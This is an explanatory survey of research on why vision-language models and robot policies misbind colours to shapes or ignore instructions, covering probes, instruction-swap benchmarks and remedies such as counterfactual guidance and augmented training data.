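A matching score may be poor because the vectors don't contain the pairing of colour and shape, or because both contain it in forms that the cosine score fails to compare. Koishigarina and colleagues set out to determine which explanation is correct.

They first confirmed the failure on three sets of computer-generated images with two objects each. CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one in 50% to 58% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They then tested image and text vectors separately with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector. Each probe predicted the colour of one shape, such as the cube. On CLEVR, a set of simple coloured shapes, the probes were right for 96% of image vectors and 100% of text vectors, on pairs left out of their training.

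Guessing among the eight colours would be right 12.5% of the time, but that baseline is too low, because a list of the two colours in the picture would already narrow the choice to two. The researchers therefore also trained encoders to register colours without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders' vectors were right 66% of the time for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP's vectors did better, so those vectors contain more than a list of colours, but the margin is much smaller than the comparison with guessing suggests.

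Another experiment, adapted from a test in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024), resembles the search for a red key among red balls and blue keys. Each image contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contain one red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of attributes is the same with or without it. A linear classifier working on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy among up to 35 objects, while comparing the same images with captions did no better than guessing. Having more objects does weaken the information in the image vectors, where the accuracy of the colour probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

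The most direct evidence comes from a small repair. The researchers left both networks unchanged and multiplied every text vector by a single matrix A, so that the comparison became

f(x) · A g(y).

The repair trains the matrix A on correct and swapped captions. It can work only if the text network gives the two captions different vectors, because otherwise the gap between their scores, f(x) · A (g(y) − g(y′)), would be zero for any A. The repair raised the score from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, and from 53% to 97% and from 50% to 94% on the other two sets. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in CLIP. Gains on photographs were smaller. A matrix trained on ordinary captioned photographs raised the score from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps and from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test.

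A robot with this problem would fail to match the phrase to the right object even if it saw everything correctly. The image vector encodes that the key is red, and the phrase's vector encodes that "red" goes with "key", but the score used to compare the two vectors doesn't reflect that they agree. A better camera or image network might therefore change nothing, but a small change to how the system compares words with images might solve the problem.

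### Why the two networks disagree

Koishigarina and colleagues say they tested their repair for binding, not for generalisation to new pairs. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) addresses generalisation and offers an explanation for the mismatch.

They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object:

f(red key and blue ball) ≈ u(red key) + u(blue ball).

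This looks like another bag, but it is a bag of objects, and it can keep the pairings apart. Split each object's vector into a part for its colour, a part for its shape, and a remainder w that belongs to the particular pair:

u(red key) = u(red) + u(key) + w(red key).

Subtract the vector of the scene with swapped colours, and all the colour and shape parts cancel. What remains is

w(red key) + w(blue ball) − w(blue key) − w(red ball).

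The two scenes therefore differ only in their remainders, which are a fairly small part of the whole. In one set of tests, colours and shapes alone accounted for up to 71% of the variation in image vectors and 84% in text vectors, and whole objects for up to 84% and 92%. But a probe still identified objects from 85% of the image vectors and 99% of the text vectors after the researchers subtracted the colour and shape parts.

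To match a phrase with an image, the two networks need compatible remainders. This would be easy if both had learned a rule that determines w(red key), and hard if each had in effect memorised a separate remainder for every pair. Uselis and colleagues looked for a rule by training small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a description of the colours and shapes in each scene. They tested these networks on scenes made entirely of colour-shape pairs not seen in training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but probes could identify the objects themselves from the predicted image vectors less than 20% of the time.

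The researchers conclude that CLIP combines colour and shape in a complicated way that differs for each colour-shape pair, and that this probably stops its image and text encoders from agreeing. The evidence is indirect, because a predictor can miss a rule that exists, though this is less likely because two other types of predictor also failed. The evidence is also limited to synthetic scenes.

Comparing two vectors doesn't inherently cause the problem. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, controlling how many of the possible objects appeared. These encoders received written codes for the objects instead of pictures, but further experiments with pictures gave similar results. With enough variety in training, the encoders became almost perfect at recognising objects with new combinations of attributes. They needed to see about half of the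 possible objects when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. With 125,000 possible objects, the largest case, raising the share from 30% to 40% took performance from below chance to nearly perfect.

The successful encoders seem to multiply attributes as well as add them. A small example shows why this helps. Let red = (1, 2), blue = (2, 1), key = (1, 3) and ball = (2, 1). Adding all four gives (6, 7), whichever colour belongs to which shape. If each object is instead the product of its colour and shape, taken number by number, the scenes come apart:

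- red key and blue ball: (1, 6) + (4, 1) = (5, 7);
- blue key and red ball: (2, 3) + (2, 2) = (4, 5).

Multiplication also applies to any pair, so two encoders that use it can give a red key matching vectors even if neither was trained on one. Among about 500 encoders that the researchers trained, a formula with products best described the vectors of those that generalised best. The same formula failed to describe how CLIP represents objects.

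### Models that process words and image together

CLIP computes the image vector before comparing it with the text. Many later vision-language models instead let the words and parts of the image influence each other inside the network, much like the cross-modal attention that helped Qiu and colleagues' network on gSCAN. This can help a model connect a colour with the right object, but doesn't guarantee it. VinVL, one of the better models that Thrush and colleagues tested, processes words and image together, but its group score was 14.50%, lower than guessing would give.

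According to Koishigarina and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 vision-language model that takes its image network from CLIP, performed poorly on the original version of the odd-object search. Since a classifier could find the red sphere in CLIP's image vectors, the problem may be how LLaVA-1.5 uses the network's output, not the output itself. Comparing the two experiments can't settle this, because the classifier was specially trained to extract the information, whereas LLaVA-1.5 was tested by asking it.

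Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models bind features using indices that depend on location in the image and not on what is there. Roughly, "red" and "key" go together because both carry the index for the same place. They also traced binding errors to failures of this indexing, which is a different fault from CLIP's. If a robot's model attached the wrong index to "red", it would represent the blue key as red, and realigning the words would not help.

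Assouel and colleagues describe binding failures in vision-language models as persistent, so the problem continued after CLIP. But the scores of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to how often 2026 models make such errors, because newer models differ in size, training data and the way they combine words with images.

### What a robot inherits

Robot policies often use only the image network or only the text network of a contrastive encoder. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs trained on the same robot data. One fine-tunes PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that joins SigLIP's image network to a language model. The other uses CLIP's text network, with its weights frozen, alongside a separate image network, a ResNet.

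Neither design chooses an object by comparing a CLIP image vector with a CLIP text vector, so neither automatically has the problem of a mismatch between them. The ResNet design receives text vectors that probably keep each colour paired with its shape, and has to learn from robot data how to connect them with what its own image network detects. PaliGemma has already learned from images and text how to connect SigLIP's image network with its language model. A modular pipeline that uses CLIP's score directly to find "the red key" in a whole camera image would be much more vulnerable to the mismatch, although cutting out the objects first should help.

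The PaliGemma policy did better than the ResNet policy on every kind of navigation task that Glossop and colleagues tried. The ResNet policy could follow simple requests to go to an object but struggled with complex instructions. Better binding could have contributed to the difference, but so could PaliGemma's size, its image network or its knowledge of language. Glossop and colleagues didn't measure binding in either policy.

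Glossop and colleagues also compared two PaliGemma policies that differed only in their robot data. One was trained on standard data, and the other was also trained on examples in which the same view led to different actions under different instructions. On a real robot arm, the two performed similarly when the scene contained only the objects needed for the task. With other objects present, the policy trained on the extra examples succeeded about twice as often. Glossop and colleagues attribute the standard policy's failures to ignoring the instruction. Since both policies started from the same pretrained model, testing how well that model binds colours to shapes before robot training could not have predicted the difference.

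Fine-tuning could also damage an ability that the pretrained model had. Outside robotics, Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on some pairs of colour and shape and tested it on others. With one object per image, accuracy on the held-out pairs fell from 92.39% to 78.54%. With two objects, the fine-tuned model reached 86.91% on the training pairs but only 0.25% on held-out pairs, where guessing would score 20%. Lewis and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. The wrong labels paired with each training image may explain why the score was so low. An image of a blue cube and a red cylinder, both training pairs, would come with the wrong labels "blue cylinder" and "red cube", which were both held out. If the training labels followed this pattern, the model repeatedly learned to reject phrases that were correct in the test, much as agents in gSCAN may have learned to avoid red squares.

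Robot demonstrations usually cover far fewer objects than web data, so similar damage is plausible. It isn't inevitable, since the version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on swapped captions still performed as well on ordinary image classification. To find out what happens in a robot, researchers would need to measure binding in the same network before and after robot training, then count how often the policy reaches for the wrong object. Scenes with a red ball and a blue key beside the red key would be the most informative, especially if the robot makes fewer mistakes when the other objects are green and yellow.

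## Robots given a different instruction in a familiar scene

An instruction swap changes the request but keeps the scene the same. It can show which object the finished robot will reach for, which testing the pretrained model can't. Suppose a robot picks up the red key when the user asks for it. If it also picks up the red key when asked for the blue ball, the first success was no evidence that it understood "the red key".

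### Reading a table of choices

In a hypothetical test, a room contains a red key, a red ball, a blue key and a blue ball. The tester resets the room to exactly the same state before each trial and gives one of four instructions. The table shows where five robots would go.

| Instruction | Grounds correctly | Ignores language | Uses colour only | Uses shape only | Exchanges "key" and "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
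| "the red key" | red key | red key | red key or red ball | red key or blue key | red ball |
| "the red ball" | red ball | red key | red key or red ball | red ball or blue ball | red key |
| "the blue key" | blue key | red key | blue key or blue ball | red key or blue key | blue ball |
| "the blue ball" | blue ball | red key | blue key or blue ball | red ball or blue ball | blue key |
| Correct choices | 4 | 1 | 2 on average | 2 on average | 0 |

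Four of the five robots can reach the red key when asked for it, so testing that instruction alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish them well. Counting correct choices isn't enough either, because the robot that uses only colour and the one that uses only shape have the same average. The robot that swaps two words is much closer to working properly than the one that ignores language, because every word affects where it goes, but it scores lower.

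A tester can make lucky passes rare by requiring the robot to follow every instruction in a scene. A robot that always goes to the same object never passes. A robot that picks an object at random each time passes once in 4⁴ = 256 attempts, and one that uses only colour and breaks ties at random passes once in 2⁴ = 16.

Different causes can produce the same table of results. A robot that swaps the meanings of "red" and "blue" makes the same choices as one whose camera swaps the two colours. If every object is where it was in training, a robot that has learned to go to a particular place for each phrase can't be distinguished from one that links each phrase to the right object. To rule out learned places, the tester has to move the objects as well as change the words.

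*ManipScope* (Li, Li et al., 2026) did both with two robot policies in simulation, π₀.₅ and Motus, which predicts video of the scene along with its actions. The scene held a red, a blue and a green block. The instruction asked for the red or the blue one, and those two blocks had swapped places in half the trials. The table shows which block the gripper touched first, in 40 trials per row.

| Policy | Requested block | Red first | Blue first | Green first |
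|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | red | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| π₀.₅ | blue | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Motus | red | 25 | 6 | 9 |
| Motus | blue | 23 | 7 | 10 |

The two rows for Motus are almost the same, so the colour word made little difference to its choice. It still succeeded in 40% of trials, mostly because it tended to pick red and the tester often asked for red. It followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs of trials with the same layout, compared with 29 of 40 for π₀.₅. Most of the time when π₀.₅ made an error, it also reached for the red block when told to pick blue, so it may have a weaker preference for red.

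### Familiar scenes with new requests

Fang and colleagues ran a larger swap test on VLAs trained for the LIBERO benchmark. Their own benchmark, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), keeps LIBERO's scenes and requests things that the robot could do there but has had little or no training to do. Its 50 tasks, with 50 trials each, form four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) requests objects that were only background in training.
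- CF-Object (10 tasks) requests a different object from the one in the original task.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) introduces new targets into tasks with several steps.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) requests objects that were absent from the robot's fine-tuning data.

Fang and colleagues call behaviour *faithful* if the robot follows the new instruction and *biased* if it follows the scene's original task. They measure each behaviour by how often the robot contacts the relevant object and how often it completes the task. The contact rate for faithful behaviour is the grounding rate. Each cell below gives the faithful contact rate followed by the biased one.

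| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 6.8% / 84.7% | 70.9% / 37.1% | 39.3% / 61.3% |
| CF-Object | 2.0% / 99.6% | 6.0% / 59.4% | 11.4% / 68.8% |
| CF-Long | 4.0% / 62.9% | 20.4% / 83.1% | 51.6% / 58.4% |
| CF-OOD | 6.0% / 87.3% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 20.7% / 74.0% |
| Average | 4.7% / 83.6% | 28.8% / 63.0% | 30.8% / 65.6% |

Success rates are lower but show the same pattern. On average, π₀.₅ completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the original task instead in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% and the original one in 78.6%.

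Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to a *vision shortcut*, essentially the scene shortcut described earlier. They tested this explanation by removing the instruction from the standard LIBERO tasks. Success fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for π₀.₅, from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π₀.

The tasks in LIBERO-Goal all take place in the same scene, so the view doesn't reveal which one the user wants. Without an instruction, the three policies succeeded in 10.0%, 3.4% and 10.2% of trials. With one, they all exceeded 95%. The policies therefore use language when their training data require it. In LIBERO-Object, where the scene can identify the task, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% without an instruction and 98.4% with one.

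A missing instruction is unusual for these policies, which complicates the comparison. With no instruction, π₀ completed 15.6% of the standard long tasks. With the new instructions in CF-Long, it completed the original long tasks in 63.1% of trials. The two sets of tasks may not match exactly, but the gap is large. π₀ apparently needs some instruction to act normally, even when it doesn't follow that instruction. Its 18.5% average without instructions may therefore understate how much it relies on the scene.

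Fang and colleagues also removed the original target from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. Average contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Removing an object would help even a robot that chose at random, but not this much. With five objects, for example, its chance of being right would rise only from 20% to 25%. π₀ touched the requested object in 92.7% of these trials, so it could usually follow the instruction once the original target was gone. OpenVLA-OFT did so in only 31.9%, so the original target's presence can't account for all its failures.

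A real robot arm made two kinds of error. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ on demonstrations from each scene, 20 of one task and one of each of two alternatives. One scene had three identical cups, and another had three identical cans of corn. The table shows which cup or can the robot tried to pick up in ten trials per instruction.

| Requested object | Demonstrations | Object the robot went for |
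|---|---|---|
| Middle cup | 20 | middle 10 |
| Left cup | 1 | middle 8, left 2 |
| Right cup | 1 | middle 7, right 3 |
| Can on the table | 20 | table 9, plate 1 |
| Can on the plate | 1 | plate 8, bowl 2 |
| Can in the bowl | 1 | bowl 5, plate 5 |

Whenever the robot got the left or right cup wrong, it went to the familiar middle cup, as one would expect if it often disregarded the words. With the cans, an instruction to go to a different one always steered the robot away from the familiar can on the table. But when told to go to the can in the bowl, it went to the one on the plate half the time. This looks like misgrounding, although the robot may instead have misjudged which can was in the bowl. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one policy can disregard an instruction in one scene and misground it in another.

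### Nonsense words and missing objects

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that success on LIBERO mostly reflects memorisation. The standard test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions and objects, and changes only the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to notice. Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and backgrounds. The performance of OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅ nearly collapsed both when objects moved and when the task changed.

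Their most striking examples concern the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket":

- When the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm made almost the same movement and still picked up the dressing.
- When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle normally stood.
- When they put a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup.

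Zhou and colleagues conclude that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions. But the episodes are illustrative, with no success counts, and none of the altered tasks has a correct target. The instruction "xxx" is meaningless, and a robot can't pick up a bottle that isn't there. A robot that understood every valid instruction might still fall back on a familiar movement in these cases because it was never trained to refuse.

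*InstructMove* (2026) tested the policy π₀.₅ with valid and invalid instructions in 100 fixed scenes. The policy could use a valid description to locate a newly requested object. When the instruction named an object that was absent, the policy still reached for something in 99% of trials and lifted something in 66%. With the vague word "object", it reached for something every time. A policy can therefore act on impossible instructions and still use valid ones, at least in some scenes.

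How strongly a policy reacts also depends on how the instruction is changed. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, reports that π₀.₅ and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, reacted comparatively little when the instruction named objects that weren't there. They reacted strongly to empty instructions and even more to changed directions. A tester who tried only one of these changes could conclude either that the policies rely heavily on language or that they hardly use it.

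Familiar routines can also override part of an instruction. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove separately, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. Fang and colleagues trained a robot to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they asked for only the apple, the robot often put the apple on the tray and then added the banana anyway.

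Changing the instruction can show whether the words affect the robot's choice and, with enough instructions, which words do. This can distinguish ignoring the words from misgrounding them, but it can't show whether the robot misperceives the objects or misunderstands the words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong choice in their own tests could mean either that the robot misperceived the objects or that it ignored the words.

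### Newer robots and shared attributes

ManipScope tests newer policies than LIBERO-CF does, in simulated scenes with two robot arms. Its main swap test uses ten scenes, each with two to four possible targets. For each starting state, the robot runs once per target, with an instruction such as "Pick up the red block". It passes that state only if the first object it moves is the right one in every run.

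Ten policies passed 39 of 1,000 starting states, or 3.9%. A robot that chose at random would pass 16%, because many scenes have only two targets. The policies did worse because in 68% of states they moved the same object first under every instruction, compared with 33% for the random chooser. A tool-using agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 passed 44 of 50 states, so the requests were not too hard.

The policies' preferences make ordinary success rates misleading. In a scene with two blocks of different sizes, the ten policies moved the smaller block first in 89 of 100 trials when asked for it, but moved the larger block first in only 8 of 100 when asked for that one. The standard evaluation includes two more policies, and its target is always the smaller block. The success rate there was 77.0%, but it fell to 1.2% in a scene where the target is always a block on a plate and most policies prefer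 the block beside it.

Li and colleagues traced these preferences to the training demonstrations. They swapped the instructions on three unmodified training tasks, in which the scripted demonstrations always handle the red block or the smallest block first. In 100 trials, five of six policies never moved the blue block first when asked to. For the size task, the researchers recorded their prediction in advance, and the results confirmed it. When asked for the largest block, eight policies moved it first in 1 of 160 trials and moved the smallest first in 145. Since these scenes came from the training tasks, unfamiliar scenes can't explain the failures.

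Even so, the wording affected most of these policies. In the scene with three coloured blocks, changing "red" to "blue" altered the opening movement of nine of twelve policies by about three times as much as repeating the same instruction did. But only LingBot-VA started fully towards the named block. π₀.₅ did so partly, and for the others the change had no clear relation to where the block was. Measuring how much the arm's movement changes would therefore greatly overstate how well these policies follow instructions.

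LingBot-VA is also the clearest example of an instruction leading a robot to the wrong object. It passed all ten starting states in the three-colour scene, so it can connect colour words with blocks. Another scene had two blocks, and the instruction specified either "the block that is not red" or "the block that is not blue". LingBot-VA failed under both instructions in eight of ten states. With no instruction, it usually moved the non-red block first, but it never did so when the instruction specified that block. The simplest explanation is that it follows the colour word and ignores the "not". In a table of choices, this behaviour would look like that of the robot that exchanges two words.

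*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar error with colour and position. In training, the word "red" went with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object on top, the word could still send the arm down, away from the object. In other cases, the policy ignored the colour and reached for the top object, which could also be the wrong one.

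There is less evidence about scenes where other objects share only one attribute with the target, as the red ball and blue key do. In a ManipScope task that specified both a colour and a kind of object, the first object touched matched only one of the two in 14 of 35 trials. The trials covered five robot policies and two general-purpose AI agents, and some contacts may have been accidental. The instruction stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether a different colour or shape word would have changed the choice. Swapping the instruction among all four combinations of two colours and two shapes would show this.

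### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues tried to make existing policies follow language better without retraining them. Their method, *counterfactual action guidance*, computes two movements from the same camera images: a_cond uses the instruction and a_uncond doesn't. The robot then carries out

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

The term in brackets is the change the instruction makes to the movement. At ω = 1 the robot behaves as usual, and higher values exaggerate the change.

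For example, suppose the familiar object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. The arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 4 cm to the left with it. The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right, which is not enough to send the arm toward the requested object. At ω = 1.5 the arm moves 1 cm to the left, and at ω = 3 it moves 8 cm to the right. If the instruction makes no difference, the part in brackets is zero and no value of ω can help.

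Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π₀ and π₀.₅ and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, because too much guidance made the movements inaccurate. They obtained a_uncond either by leaving out the instruction or by training a separate vision-only model. The table gives average contact with the requested object on LIBERO-CF, followed by success.

| Policy | No guidance | Instruction left out | Separate vision-only model |
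|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% / 0.4% | 5.8% / 0.9% | 11.3% / 2.1% |
| π₀ | 28.8% / 9.6% | 31.9% / 9.6% | 37.3% / 10.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8% / 13.2% | 40.5% / 16.8% | 46.3% / 21.7% |

These gains imply that the instruction was already directing the arm towards the right object in some failed trials, but too weakly. The gains were much smaller for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied most on the scene. With the better form of guidance, π₀.₅ still missed the requested object in more than half of trials.

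On the real robot, guidance seemed to help more when the robot had a habit of picking one object than when it confused words in the instruction. In a scene with tape, mustard and a can of Pringles, the robot had mostly practised picking up the tape. Guidance raised correct choices of the other two objects from 14 to 20 out of 20. For the left and right cups, the number rose only from 5 to 7, and for the cans on the plate and in the bowl, it stayed at 13. With so few trials, the differences between scenes could be due to chance.

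Guidance also depends on what the policy has learned. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less practised real-robot tasks and ran ten trials of each:

| Demonstrations of each task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With no demonstrations, guidance helped on only one of four tasks, putting a cup on a plate, and the other three stayed at zero. Two demonstrations alone helped more than guidance alone.

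In one variation, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ with the instruction randomly left out of some examples, so that a single network could predict movements both with and without it. This is common practice in image generation, where similar guidance originated. But it reduced contact with the requested object on CF-Spatial from 39.3% to 9.5%, probably because these examples gave the policy more practice at acting without instructions.

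Zhang and colleagues independently tested the training-free version of guidance on π₀.₅. On three of the LIBERO-CF suites, it raised the share of trials in which the gripper first closed on the requested object from 17.7% to 24.7%. But success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. In contrast, Fang and colleagues report that guidance preserved performance on the real-robot tasks used in training.

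Guidance didn't help overall when the objects had moved. In one case, the alphabet soup had moved and butter now stood in its old place. The gripper first closed on the soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and in 5 with it. Most of the other closures were on the butter. The robot had learned to associate the word "soup" partly with a place, so strengthening the word's influence also amplified the error. Guidance can correct a robot that gives too little weight to the instruction, but it can make misgrounding worse.

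### Adding alternative instructions to the training data

Glossop and colleagues instead changed the training data. They argue that a policy learns to use language only if the instruction adds information about the right action that the camera view doesn't already provide. They measure this by the mutual information between action a and instruction ℓ, given the observation o:

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | ℓ, o),

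where H is again uncertainty. Suppose the room with four objects appears in training with all four instructions, equally often, and each leads to a different object. The view alone leaves two bits of uncertainty about the target, and the instruction removes both. If the room only ever appears with "the red key", there is no uncertainty to remove. A policy can then ignore the instruction and still reproduce every demonstration.

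Their method, CAST, adds alternatives to existing recordings in three steps:

1. It finds points in a recording where the robot could have done something else, such as the start of a turn.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes a different instruction and a simple command that fits it. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the alternative might be to go to a door, with the command "turn left".
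3. A simpler policy, which can already follow such commands, generates a short movement from that point. CAST adds the new instruction and movement to the training data.

Human judges found about 70% of the resulting alternative instructions and movements correct. The most common fault was a movement that would probably have led to a collision.

The policy trained on these data still did better in real-world navigation. Glossop and colleagues ran 645 trials of five systems on tasks such as moving to an orange chair or along a glass wall. They report a 27% improvement over an otherwise identical policy trained without the alternatives. The difference appears larger in the individual results, where the policy trained with the alternatives succeeded in 68 of 135 trials and the other in 23 of 135.

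Some of the navigation tasks swap one instruction for another, such as passing to the left or right of an object. When the object was a chair, the standard policy succeeded in 1 of 10 trials and the CAST policy in 5. When it was a pillar, the standard policy succeeded in all 10 trials and the CAST policy in 2. The standard policy therefore did not always ignore language, and the new data worsened performance on at least one pair of instructions.

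In the robot-arm comparison described earlier, CAST helped mainly when distracting objects were present. The individual results for trials with those objects add up to 32 successes in 60 with CAST and 19 in 60 without it, although the paper lists a total of 35 for CAST.

Three of the arm's tasks asked it to put a mushroom in different places:

| Instruction, with distractors present | Standard policy | CAST policy |
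|---|---|---|
| Put the mushroom in the pot | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Put the mushroom on the cloth | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Put the mushroom on the plate | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The standard policy's results are consistent with a strong bias toward the plate, because it succeeded only when the instruction happened to match that bias. Lack of skill can't explain its failures with the pot, since the same policy put the mushroom in the pot in 8 of 10 trials without distractors. But Glossop and colleagues also saw it hesitate between plausible actions, and success counts don't show where the mushroom ended up in the failed trials.

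CAST used no new camera images or human demonstrations, and both policies had the same kind of network, so its gains support the view that policies neglect language partly because their training data allow it. The comparison isn't a perfect test of that explanation, because CAST also increased the amount and variety of language in training, which alone could account for some of the benefit.

A robot trained on different instructions for the same scene can still learn the instruction shortcut, in which it responds to an instruction by reaching for the object's usual place. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* attributes this error to training data in which the same instruction rarely requires different actions in different scenes. Its remedy is to add examples where it does, and to train on each demonstration together with its counterpart. To avoid both shortcuts, a robot needs training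 on different instructions that lead to different objects in the same scene, and on the same instruction in scenes where the object has moved.

A policy that responds better to changed instructions doesn't necessarily respond better to moved objects. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, APT, a policy trained to reduce such shortcuts, reached the requested object more often than π₀.₅ when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%), but did worse when the objects moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

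The demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues report that LingBot-VA and π₀.₅ trained on the same RoboTwin demonstrations as other policies in ManipScope. In those demonstrations, the instruction never has to distinguish one block from another. LingBot-VA still followed every colour instruction in all ten starting states, and π₀.₅ did so in six. Both had already trained on other robot data, but that alone doesn't explain their success. Four other policies in the test had too, and none of them followed every colour instruction in more than one of the ten states.

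## Reading and altering the agent's internal states

A robot's choices alone often don't show whether it misperceived the objects or ignored the words. Researchers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it turns the image and instruction into movement. They can train linear probes on these numbers, as Koishigarina and colleagues did on CLIP's vectors, to see whether a property such as the key's colour can be read from them. They can also intervene by changing the numbers to see whether the robot then chooses a different object.

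### Training a probe

To find out whether a policy represents the colour of each object in a room, a researcher can:

1. run the policy in many rooms and record the activations h of one layer;
2. label each recording with the true colour of one object, such as the one on the left;
3. train a classifier to predict the label from h, without changing the policy;
4. test the classifier on held-out combinations, such as red keys after training on red balls and blue keys;
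5. repeat this for other layers and for other properties, including which object is the target.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, used the probe

ŷ = σ(Wh + b),

where training sets W and b, and σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. Each entry of ŷ is the estimated probability that one statement is true, such as "the bowl is on the plate".

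They applied it to OpenVLA, training two probes for each of its 33 sets of activations (one initial set and one per layer). One probe predicted relations between objects. The other predicted whether the gripper held an object and which object the arm should move towards next. The data came from five successful episodes of each of ten LIBERO tasks, and no episode was used for both training and testing. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers but clearly lower for the initial set.

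This seems to show that OpenVLA represents its target, but the test was easy. The robot always had to put one of two black bowls on a plate, and the other objects never changed places between tasks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variety made high accuracy easier. They removed statements that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but a probe that always outputs "false" is still 95% accurate on a statement that is true in 5% of frames. And because every episode succeeded, the arm always approached the object the user named. The probe could have been detecting either the named object or the one the arm was approaching, and only failures in which the arm approaches a different object can show which.

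### Checking what the probe has learned by itself

A linear probe can only weight and add activations, which limits its ability to work out an answer that the network hasn't already worked out. But it can still memorise its training examples. Each of OpenVLA's layers gives the probe 4,096 numbers, enough to fit almost any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 examples, so accuracy on the training examples means very little.

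Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes of language models. Their main example is a probe that predicts each word's part of speech. In the *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. The language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

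| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe is hardly more accurate, and it can memorise nearly all the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model.

For the red key, the equivalent control would assign each kind of object a random colour label, so red keys might be labelled green and red balls yellow. Testing on held-out combinations also guards against memorisation, because a memorised label for red balls doesn't help with red keys.

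*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that random labels can create a trivial task, in which the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make the probe look unselective, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed to predict random labels. If a layer identifies each word, it also makes any fixed label for that word easy to predict. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations.

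A probe for the target needs a further control, because the instruction names the target. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, kept a LIBERO scene fixed and changed the name of the requested object. Probes at layer 8, layer 16 and the final layer of OpenVLA identified the requested object every time, but so did a probe on activations from the words alone. A probe on activations from the image alone was right half the time, as expected when the same image comes with two instructions. The perfect score therefore shows that the name was still present in the later layers, but not that OpenVLA had connected it with an object in the scene.

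Their harder test describes the target by its position instead of naming it, as in "the object to the left of the ramekin". The probe detected the change of target in all 180 test pairs, compared with 59.4% from the words alone and 65.6% when the researchers shuffled the images. The image clearly contributed, so this is better evidence that OpenVLA's activations identify an instructed object in the scene.

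### Why a readable property may have no effect

Suppose a layer contains just two numbers. The first encodes where the target usually is, and the second encodes which object the user named. If later layers use only the first number, a probe can read the named object perfectly from the second, but changing the second will not affect the arm's movement.

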